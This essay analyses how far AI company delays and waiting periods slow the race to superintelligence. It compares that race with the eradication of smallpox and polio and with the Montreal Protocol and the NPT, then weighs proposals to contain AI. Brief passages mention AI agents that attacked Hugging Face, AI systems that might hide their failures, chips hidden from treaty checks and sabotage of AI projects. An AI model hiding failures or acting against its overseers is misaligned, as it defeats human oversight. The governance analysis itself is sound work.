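The audits could still reduce the danger. If they led all three developers in Gan's model to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, a slightly larger drop than if one developer almost stopped capability research. The drop would be larger if the developers didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Adding the common rule on speed would bring the risk down to 4%. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, which limits how far it can reassure rivals.

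### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

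Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, calculates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing how far Anthropic might fall behind and Lifland was estimating how much extra time the world would get. While Anthropic delays the training run, other companies keep working and its own research continues.

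Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much those days would reduce the risk. When all developers race, a month's delay for everyone lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 in the 75% scenario and by 0.017 in the 25% scenario. A delay of two and a half days would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. That is a small part of the danger, but a large benefit for six weeks of one company's time.

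Anthropic also announced an experiment that could matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period would slow every round in which AI helps build better AI, whereas a single late training run causes only one delay.

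Amodei wants a law requiring such a wait of every leading developer, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for this law are about two months and three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The AI Futures Project supports the idea but would make the wait longer.

### Incumbents and China

Some critics suspect that calls for restraint mostly serve the companies that make them. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. The timing of Anthropic's June report added to the suspicion. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in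 Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) added that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the sale days earlier, at a valuation close to $1 trillion.

A company in that position gains when people believe its technology is extraordinarily powerful, and perhaps when rules are hard for newcomers to meet. This is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. Self-interest also doesn't explain a lone delay well, since the delay gives rivals a chance to get ahead.

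Gan points out that if all developers comply equally with a common speed limit, they keep their relative positions, which benefits whoever is leading. A limit on only the most capable models would let followers catch up, as they do when companies pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may object when rivals agree to slow down. Gan would distinguish agreements about research speed or safety from agreements about prices or output, but concedes that the model can't show that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

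The other common objection is that slowing down would let China gain ground. Amodei replies that coordinated pacing need not end the United States' lead, particularly if it keeps its controls on chip exports. Mowshowitz strongly supports this reply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agreeing that there are other ways to slow China down and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

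If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a six-week delay by the whole American industry would use up a fifth of its lead. Anthropic's delay on its own uses up almost none of that lead, because OpenAI's best model is roughly level with Anthropic's. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay achieves very little if the danger depends on the fastest developer.

The AI Futures Project would accept a much longer delay. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China it is serious about a deal. The project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests domestic regulation may be a good place to start. But a signal to China is most useful if the US government is willing to negotiate, and in the week of the accord Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star reported.

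### What a lone step can change

One developer's delay may matter most for how it changes what rivals expect. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race only because each expects the others to. If one company makes a real sacrifice to slow down, it gives its rivals some evidence that they would not be alone in slowing down. The same step would change nothing in the region where only racing is stable, because companies there would rather race even if all the others were willing to stop.

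Amodei presents Anthropic's measures partly as a demonstration that responsible practices are possible. This can help persuade lawmakers, because a company that says a waiting period would ruin it is less convincing if a competitor already has one and still makes money. Trying a rule voluntarily can also reveal problems, such as how to tell which models "advance the frontier", before it becomes law. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones.

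Mowshowitz doubts that this justifies Anthropic's broader strategy of setting an example as a leading company, which also speeds up the race to superintelligence. He considers that a poor tradeoff, because even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate and Amodei admits that a company in second place can set an example too.

A delay is a better demonstration than a lead because it doesn't push rivals to go faster, but its value as a signal still depends on whether they expect it to last. Anthropic chose the timing and length of its six-week delay and could end it at any time. Rivals who remember that Anthropic weakened a pledge in February may reasonably wonder whether it would wait another six weeks if they had overtaken it.

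## What disease eradication teaches about the last holdouts

Companies are more willing to slow down AI development if they trust their rivals to do the same. Countries face a similar problem with infectious diseases, because a disease disappears for good only when every country gets rid of it. They eradicated smallpox in 1977. They have been trying to eradicate polio since 1988, but the wild virus still circulates in two countries.

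### Why one country can keep a disease alive

Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) distinguishes three levels of success against a disease. A government *controls* a disease if its policies keep the disease rarer than it would be if people only looked after themselves. A country *eliminates* a disease if it controls the disease well enough to prevent epidemics within its borders. *Eradication* means every country has eliminated the disease at the same time.

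How many people a country has to vaccinate depends on R₀, the average number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a country vaccinates a share p of its people, this number falls to (1 − p) × R₀, and the disease dies out there once it is below 1. The share that a country needs to vaccinate is therefore

p꜀ = 1 − 1/R₀.

According to Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication*, polio has an R₀ of about 6, so a country needs to vaccinate about 83% of its people. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the share to over 92%.

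To eradicate a disease, even the country with the lowest vaccination rate must vaccinate enough people to stop it from spreading. Suppose nine countries of equal size vaccinate 95% of their people against polio and a tenth vaccinates 60%. The average is 91.5%, but the virus keeps circulating in the tenth country and travellers carry it abroad. The average would be enough only if people from all ten countries mixed as freely as neighbours do. Travellers brought smallpox back to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

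A country can protect its own people while a disease persists elsewhere. Brooks pointed out that an islander could build a dike around their own land, and vaccination works the same way. The United States had no smallpox in 1968, but its doctors gave 14.2 million vaccinations that year to keep it out. The vaccinations cost $92.8 million, and nine people died from complications, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*.

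Eradication is therefore a strict weakest-link good, but if one country holds out, others can still protect themselves from the disease. The holdout mainly forces them to keep paying for their own defences.

### The last country's choice

Barrett's 2003 model of eradication combines epidemiology with game theory. Let p be the share of people vaccinated at home and q the share vaccinated abroad. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how much of the risk of infection comes from within the country. An unvaccinated person's risk is then proportional to

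R₀ × [p꜀ − αp − (1 − α)q].

If α is 0.8 and 70% of a country's people are vaccinated against polio, the risk there falls by a fifth when other countries raise their rate from 70% to 83%. Its government then has less reason to vaccinate more people. Barrett therefore finds that countries tend to do less when others do more, as long as they are only trying to control a disease.

Another incentive pulls the other way. A country that eliminates a disease before its neighbours has to keep vaccinating in case the disease comes back. But if all the others have already eliminated it, the last country can eradicate it and stop vaccinating for good. Each country's choice therefore depends on what the others do, and Barrett distinguishes four cases:

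- **Eradication isn't worth its cost to the world.** Countries control the disease and leave it at that.
- **Elimination pays every country, whatever the others do.** The disease disappears without any agreement.
- **Elimination pays a country only once all the others have done it.** This is a coordination game, like the one the Texas students played, and countries need only be confident that the rest will finish.
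- **Elimination doesn't pay the last country even then, although the world would gain.** This is a prisoner's dilemma, and confidence in the others is not enough.

To illustrate the difference between the last two cases, suppose that eliminating a disease costs each country $50 million and that eradication would be worth $70 million to each, compared with having the disease everywhere. If other countries' vaccination programmes already give the last country $10 million of that benefit, eliminating the disease is worth another $60 million to it, so it goes ahead. If they already give it $40 million, elimination is worth only another $30 million, and the country would lose $20 million by going ahead, even though every country would be better off with eradication than with the disease everywhere.

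The last country also has no selfish reason to consider what the others would save. If there were nine others, they could cover its loss for a little over $2 million each, which would be worth paying if they valued an end to vaccination at more than that. They can't rely on the World Health Organization (WHO) to force the country to act. Barrett explains that the WHO's constitution lets it adopt regulations against the spread of disease but not punish countries that ignore them. It has mostly had to rely on persuasion, including publicly naming countries that fall behind.

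### How countries ended smallpox

The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and promised 25 million doses of vaccine. WHO's member states agreed the next year, but in the first half of the 1960s the campaign received only about $500,000 a year, or 0.2% of WHO's regular budget. Nobody knew where it was working, because health services reported only about one case in a hundred.

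In 1966, the member states approved an intensified programme with a budget of $2.4 million, or about $50,000 for each country that needed help. Barrett notes that the budget passed by only two votes. When the programme began on 1 January 1967, smallpox was infecting 10 to 15 million people a year and killing 1.5 to 2 million.

The health workers had excellent tools. The freeze-dried vaccine didn't need refrigeration, and one dose protected a person for at least ten years. A new two-pronged needle let each vial vaccinate four times as many people. A thousand needles cost $5, and a villager could learn to use one in 15 minutes.

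Mass vaccination alone didn't end the disease. Some districts of India reached 90% coverage and still had outbreaks in slums, in remote villages and among travelling workers. Staff who had to meet quotas repeatedly vaccinated the same schoolchildren and missed children who weren't at school.

The programme therefore moved to surveillance and containment. Teams searched villages, markets and houses for people with the rash, isolated them and vaccinated everyone nearby. Smallpox suited this method because people were not infectious for up to 17 days after catching it, and by the time they were, most felt too ill to leave their beds. This gave the teams time to find and vaccinate their contacts. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox.

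Wars repeatedly undid this progress. Refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh, which had already eliminated it. In September 1973, the disease was still endemic in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Health workers stopped it in Ethiopia in 1976, but by then people fleeing the fighting there had carried it into Somalia. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

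The intensified smallpox eradication programme cost about $298 million, of which countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million and international donors $98 million. The Center for Global Development puts the annual cost of smallpox in the late 1960s, including vaccination, care and lost work, at more than $1.35 billion, so the savings repaid the programme's whole cost in under three months. The United States, the largest donor, recovers its entire contribution every 26 days.

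The last countries to eliminate smallpox were willing to do it but needed help. India tried to eliminate the disease by itself and failed because it lacked the necessary management and expertise. It stood to gain about as much as the United States, which saved $150 million a year, and finishing the job cost India only about $17 million a year. As Barrett puts it, the problem was not a lack of incentives, so other countries had to help as well as promise to do their own part.

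### Why it can pay to help the weakest link

A rich country can gain by helping a poor one even if it cares only about itself. The economist Simon Vicary made this argument in 1990 and developed it with Todd Sandler in 2002. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) sets out the argument for two countries that each divide their wealth between ordinary consumption and a weakest-link good.

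Suppose the rich country has 10 units of wealth and the poor one has 2. Each country's welfare is the square root of the product of its consumption and the level of the good. A country with these preferences wants to spend half its wealth on the good. The poor country therefore spends 1 unit, and the rich one has no reason to spend more. The table shows what happens if the rich country gives the amount that is best for itself, either in cash or in kind (for instance, as vaccine).

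| Aid from the rich country | Level of the good | Rich country's welfare | Poor country's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 units of cash | 2 | 3.46 | 2.00 |
| 2.5 units in kind | 2.5 | 3.54 | 2.24 |

Cash and in-kind aid both benefit the two countries, but in-kind aid works better here because the poor country would spend half of any cash on other things. With these preferences, the rich country gains from giving only if the poor country has less than a third of their combined wealth.

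Lei and colleagues tested the theory on 140 students in New Zealand, who played in fixed pairs of one rich and one poor player for 30 rounds. They chose the amounts so that, in theory, cash and in-kind aid would work equally well. But in-kind aid produced more of the good when the rich player had nearly five times as much as the poor one, and cash produced more when the gap was small. When they could choose, rich players preferred to give in kind, even where it wasn't always in their interest.

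Most pairs also produced less of the good than the theory predicted. Aid can raise the level the poorer player is willing to match, but the players still have to trust each other enough to reach it, as in the Texas experiment.

Another difficulty is that each possible donor would like the others to pay. *COVID-19 Activities* (Sandler 2023) analyses two rich countries and four poor ones that can't afford to contribute. Each country's contribution costs 5, and nobody benefits unless all six are made. If the good is worth 20 to each rich country and they share the bill of 30, each gains 5. But a rich country that pays only for itself while the other covers the poor countries gains 15, and one that covers all four alone loses 5. Each rich country does better by not helping the poor ones, whatever the other does, so neither helps.

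This changes if one country has much more at stake. In Sandler's example, the good is worth 28 to one rich country and 7 to the other. The first country then gains 3 by covering all four poor countries on its own, so it does. If there were a fifth poor country, it would lose 2 by covering them all, so it wouldn't.

Barrett calculates that the United States could have paid the entire international bill for eradicating smallpox and gained about 50 times as much as it spent. Yet all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the eradication programme's first seven years, and the programme ran out of money before Sweden and others stepped in.

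Barrett offers two explanations. The United States may have hoped that others would contribute, and thought this fair because everyone would benefit. The benefits were also spread so thinly among Americans that nobody lobbied hard for the programme. The first explanation fits Sandler's example, where the country with the most at stake gains 3 by paying alone but would gain 23 if the other paid. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) concludes that the campaign very nearly failed, although its benefits were more than 400 times its cost.

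### Why polio has lasted longer

WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, when it was paralysing about 1,000 children a day in 125 countries. By 2003, cases had fallen to fewer than four a day, and the virus remained endemic in only six countries. Health officials expected to finish around 2005.

In 2003, leaders in the northern Nigerian state of Kano halted polio vaccination there, claiming that the vaccine contained the AIDS virus and drugs that caused sterility. Polio then spread across Nigeria, to ten other African countries, and to Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. It became established again in several countries that had eliminated it, including Chad and Sudan. Health workers had to run special campaigns in areas with more than 300 million people. WHO eventually persuaded Kano's leaders to resume vaccination.

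By then, the campaign had lasted 16 years, involved some 20 million volunteers and cost more than $3 billion. One local government had put all this at risk. Its leaders had nothing to gain from polio and the vaccine was free, but they didn't trust the people offering it, so more aid could not have answered their objection. The European Union responded by declining to pay for Nigeria's national programme, saying the money would be wasted. This also withheld help from Nigerians who wanted the vaccine.

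Polio is also harder to find than smallpox, because most people who catch it have no symptoms. In 2004, doctors found polio in Sudan more than three years after the last reported case there. Some strains had come from Nigeria, but genetic tests showed that others had been circulating unnoticed for three to five years.

The cheap oral polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks, because it contains a live, weakened virus that vaccinated children pass on to others. This spread usually helps, since it immunises people whom health workers never reached, but the virus occasionally regains its strength and causes outbreaks of paralysis. Some people with immune disorders also carry it for years without knowing. If countries stopped using the oral vaccine, the weakened virus could spread among unprotected children. In early results from a WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping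 was over 60%. An injected vaccine can't cause polio, but it costs more and is harder to deliver.

Afghanistan and Pakistan are now the only countries where the wild virus is endemic. They had 52 cases between them in 2025, which Herriman (2026), in *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, gives as the worldwide total, and the number has risen in 2026:

| Country | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 42 (by 23 October) |
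| Pakistan | 31 | 11 (by 30 November) |

Afghan health officials blame the increase in polio cases on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). So even with only two countries left, each can set back the other's progress against polio. The two countries plan to vaccinate at the same time, from 12 to 18 December. Pakistan alone aims to reach more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

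The last cases tend to be the most expensive to prevent. *Benchmarking the Cost per Person of Mass Treatment for Selected Neglected Tropical Diseases* notes that the last pockets of a disease are usually in hard-to-reach places or among people who refuse treatment, and that a long final phase can tire out funders. The polio campaign canceled or postponed some work for lack of money as early as 2003. Delay is also expensive. Barrett cites an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year if it could stop vaccinating against polio. If that is right, missing the 2005 target has already cost about $30 billion.

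But although the two holdouts have prevented eradication, they haven't cancelled out the benefits of vaccination elsewhere. At the 1988 rate, polio would paralyse 365,000 children a year, about 7,000 times as many as the wild virus did in 2025. Pakistan alone had an estimated 20,000 cases in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026).

### How far the comparison with AI goes

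Blomquist and colleagues compared unsafe AI development to a disease that starts in one place and crosses borders. The comparison is reasonable for how harm might spread, but most of what helped countries end smallpox is missing for AI.

| | Smallpox | Polio | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a failure easy to see? | Yes, from the rash | Often not | Often not, and an AI system might hide it |
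| Is there a cheap remedy? | Yes, a single dose of vaccine | Yes, but the cheapest vaccine can cause outbreaks | Not for misaligned superintelligence |
| Does anyone profit from the danger? | No | No | Yes, developers that save time by taking risks |
| Can the effort ever stop? | Yes, countries stopped vaccinating | Only if they can safely stop vaccinating | Not while people can build dangerous systems |
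| What is left afterwards? | Virus in two laboratories | Virus in laboratories and some patients | Published methods, chips and copies of models |

Health workers can also try again after an eradication effort fails. When smallpox returned to Bangladesh, they eliminated it a second time. The smallpox campaign succeeded after many local failures, so its success doesn't show that people could prevent a disaster that a single failure is enough to cause.

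#### Seeing failures in time

Smallpox had a visible sign, and health workers had more than a week to act on it. In this respect, AI failures are more like polio, which circulated in Sudan for years before anybody noticed. OpenAI took 12 days to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August.

Most smallpox cases went unreported until 1967, even though the rash made the disease easy to recognise. The intensified eradication programme set up a reporting system at the start and used it to decide where to send its teams. AI developers and governments could do the same with incidents and near misses without first solving alignment. But outsiders would find AI incidents harder to recognise, because they usually need a developer's own records to tell what its agents have done.

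#### Helping developers that lack the means

Like India in the 1960s, some lax developers may want to be careful but lack the skills or money. Richer developers could then gain by helping them, for the reasons Vicary gave. They could provide security staff, testing tools or tested safety methods. Giving help in kind also makes sense here, because a developer could spend a cash grant meant for safety on making its models more capable.

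The help would have to come without conditions that the recipient distrusts. Kano's leaders rejected a free vaccine because they suspected the people behind it, and a Chinese developer might suspect that American security software was a way to spy on it. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox during the Cold War, but sharing a vaccine revealed nothing about either side's weapons.

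The smallpox campaign began with a vaccine that had worked for well over a century. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, donors have no comparable remedy to supply and could only help other developers refrain from building one.

#### No date after which care can stop

Eradication attracts money because the spending eventually ends. Barrett argues that if countries can eradicate a disease, it never makes sense for them to hold it at a very low level indefinitely, because they would pay nearly the full cost of eradication every year and never get the benefit of stopping.

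AI safety may require that kind of permanent effort. Even if every developer agreed not to build superintelligence, someone would have to keep looking for smaller and smaller secret projects. The search could end if, for example, researchers found an alignment method so useful that nobody wanted to build AI without it, or if outside defences became strong enough to stop any rogue system. Until then, there would be no saving like the $1.35 billion a year to win over reluctant governments.

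Even small laboratory stocks of a virus are a danger once the disease no longer spreads naturally. In 1978, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a university laboratory. Officially, only two laboratories still hold the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. If each holder of a dangerous item independently had a 0.1% chance of losing control of it in any year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 0.2% with two holders and 63% with a thousand. A dangerous open-weight model would have many more than two holders.

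#### When the holdout profits

Nobody makes money from smallpox, and even the last country in Barrett's prisoner's dilemma only wants to avoid the cost of vaccination, which other countries can cover cheaply. A lax AI developer, by contrast, gains customers, investment and perhaps power by moving faster than its rivals.

A holdout developer's reward can also grow as others become more careful. Suppose ten developers each expect an equal share of a $100 billion market for the next generation of AI. The first to withdraw gives up $10 billion. Once nine have withdrawn, the last could have the whole market, so paying it to stop might cost $100 billion. By comparison, donors spent a total of $98 million helping all the countries that still had smallpox.

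Such payments would also give AI companies a reason to look reckless if the most reckless developer could expect the largest payment, and new companies might start up just to be paid to stop. Smallpox aid did not carry this risk, because no government would let the disease spread among its own people to attract a few thousand dollars. Aid therefore suits developers that lack the means to be careful. A developer that profits from carelessness will probably stop only if it comes to fear the danger itself or if others make carelessness unprofitable.

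## What treaties of restraint teach about holdouts

Countries have sometimes agreed to give up things they wanted to keep, such as useful chemicals or nuclear weapons. These agreements resemble AI containment more than disease eradication does, because a country can gain by breaking them. They fall into Barrett's class of mutual restraint, and AI Impacts gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example of that class.

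Payment is rarely enough to secure a treaty of restraint, though it helped the last countries with smallpox eliminate the disease. Every country is tempted to do what the treaty forbids, including the countries that would be paying, and a country can take the money and then cheat in secret. The treaty therefore has to make holdouts worse off than they would be if they joined.

### When staying out costs more than joining

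*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) explains that trade can sometimes do this. In its model, members of an agreement supply a public good, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on outsiders, who may respond with tariffs of their own.

Suppose ten countries could each give up a harmful product. Doing so costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, itself included. A country that acts alone therefore loses 3, although the world as a whole gains 15. Suppose also that free trade with a partner is worth 1 more than trade under tariffs. If k of the other nine countries have joined the agreement, a country that joins gets free trade with those k and loses it with the 9 − k outsiders. Its net gain from joining is

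k − (9 − k) − 3 = 2k − 12.

Joining leaves the country 12 worse off if no others have joined, but 6 better off if all of them have. The tipping point is six other members, beyond which the remaining countries do best to join. If free trade with each partner were worth only 0.3, even the last country would lose by joining, and the threat of tariffs would have no effect.

When there is a tipping point, countries are in much the same position as the Texas students, since both "everyone in" and "nobody in" are stable. A treaty can remove the doubt about what others will do by taking effect only after enough countries have joined to pass the tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory. Groups tried linking trade to the public good more often when a single player could start it, but they were more likely to get everyone to cooperate, and did better on balance, when linking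 required a large enough majority.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, countries meeting in Montreal agreed to cut the use of CFCs, and later agreed to phase them out.

Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers as membership grew. The protocol also took effect only once at least 11 countries, with two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg see this as a tipping point built into a treaty, and cite a 2015 study by Wagner which found that the trade ban caused other countries to follow early members in joining.

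Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply. From 1991 they could also draw on a fund, paid for by richer members, that covered the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without such help, and both joined soon after the members agreed to provide it. The protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

Anomaly contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set limits for only 38 wealthy countries and let more than 150 others free-ride on their efforts. But Anomaly doubts that treaty design explains the whole difference. Cleaner energy was much more expensive, while CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, so the trade ban had to outweigh only a modest gain from staying out. A government that expected superintelligence to make it the world's dominant power would need a far stronger reason to forgo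 superintelligence.

Near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol didn't prevent cheating. Members had reported ending production of CFC-11, which is used to make foam, by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues, who monitor the atmosphere for the US government, reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam factories using the banned gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and in 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, to roughly their earlier level.

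The Montreal Protocol's response to CFC-11 cheating in China succeeded for two reasons. Scientists could detect the gas from neighbouring countries without China's permission, and the damage was small enough to tolerate while it lasted. World emissions of CFC-11 had been above 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the increase was less than a twentieth of what the protocol had set out to stop. Because the ozone layer depends on total emissions, the cheating didn't cancel out other countries' cuts. A secret AI training run, by contrast, releases no distinctive gas that outsiders could detect, and six or seven years of cheating might be more than enough time to build a dangerous system.

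### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, restricts some countries more than others. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology.

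The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents a draft AI treaty written at MIRI, uses the agency's work as a precedent. The agency monitors more than 700 declared sites with the help of some 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Since 1997 it has also had a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview site operators. It also uses intelligence from its members, such as the satellite images and documents that helped it investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

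The NPT has 191 parties, but four states outside it have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea signed, and the IAEA later demanded a special inspection there after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions have not stopped its weapons program. Holdouts can also create more holdouts. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

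These failures have made the world more dangerous, but they haven't made everyone else's restraint pointless. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Nine countries form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 25 would form 300. A country with nuclear weapons also has strong reasons not to use them, since others could strike back. Non-proliferation therefore behaves like a weaker-link good, and each country that goes without nuclear weapons still makes the rest safer.

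Scher and colleagues don't think a treaty on superintelligence could survive similar failures. They think a single superintelligence built by a non-member would be as dangerous as a mass exchange of nuclear weapons. If they are right, a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed four times. If each dangerous AI project instead added a few percentage points of risk, limiting the number of projects to nine when there could have been 25 would be a great achievement.

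### What three AI proposals would do about a holdout

The voluntary accords that AI companies signed in 2026 have no penalties. Three proposals that are more ambitious include penalties, but they differ greatly in how they would treat a country that refused to take part.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | AI Futures Project's Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and China lead, and other countries join | The US and China first, then others with major AI projects or chip industries | None needed |
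| Computing limits | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed above 10²² | A pause on new training, then a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together | No set figure; states judge which projects threaten them |
| Means of checking | Chip tracking, inspectors, satellites, whistleblowers | Auditors in declared data centres, published research | Spying, and inspections demanded under threat |
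| Penalty | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes | Loss of the newest data centres if the deal collapses | Sabotage, rising if necessary to missile strikes |
| A country that won't sign | Can't buy AI chips and faces the same penalties | Misses out on shared AI and the wealth it creates | Is as exposed to sabotage as everyone else |

**MIRI's draft** is the strictest. It sets two limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and the upper one is slightly below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a leading model in 2024. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between the two limits. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. If members suspected a secret project, the American and Chinese governments could jointly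 order an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

A country outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from members. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could attack the project as a last resort. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty has to cover every country because if only the United States paused, the next country might catch up in six months, and if China paused too, perhaps in a couple of years.

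**Plan A** comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown". In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains that both countries would put nearly all their AI chips in data centres the other could audit. They would then let AI advance to about the level of the best human experts and hold it there while researchers worked on alignment.

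*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal in which China and America would each build their new data centres where the other could easily seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips to keep them out of the other's hands, so neither could use them to race. This penalty would discourage both countries from leaving, but it does nothing about third countries. To win them over, Plan A relies mostly on rewards, offering data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the profits. Alexander thinks they could do little without China and America anyway.

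**Deterrence by sabotage** needs no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world with AI, or risked losing control of it, could expect rivals to disable the project. They might start by bribing insiders or quietly corrupting the training data, then launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and bomb the data centre only if all else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a moratorium without such threats "toothless", because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They would track chips like enriched uranium to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states.

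### Cheating in secret

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5% could still be a large number. If a country had the equivalent of 3 million H100s and hid 1.5% of them, it would have 45,000 hidden chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the upper limit they propose on training. At the same efficiency, 45,000 would take about six hours.

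They can reply that they set the limit well below the point where they expect AI to become dangerous. But that margin would shrink as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for the same result kept falling by two thirds a year, after five years 45,000 chips could do what takes about 11 million today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, which is much harder to monitor than a large data centre. Its best defence may be whistleblowers, since a secret project needs skilled staff and the draft offers asylum to those who report one.

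Plan A's defence is that cheats would be too slow. Alexander reports an estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement, by which time the open projects should have solved alignment. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the project's members had different intuitions about this and remain substantially uncertain. All these estimates depend on outside checks, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

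### Escalation to war

A penalty deters only if the prize isn't worth the risk. Suppose a superintelligence project costs $50 billion and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. A government would still have reason to try if it valued success at more than $500 billion, and many would value world dominance at far more than that. Rivals might then have to carry out their threats.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that sabotaging AI projects could lead to war, especially if developers learn to protect them against hackers and spies, leaving missiles as the only threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that sabotage keeps the peace only if each side can see what the other is doing and stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that governments can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which attack would follow which step, building data centres far from cities, and promising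 not to fortify them. MIRI's draft would require attackers to state publicly what they were targeting and what would make them stop.

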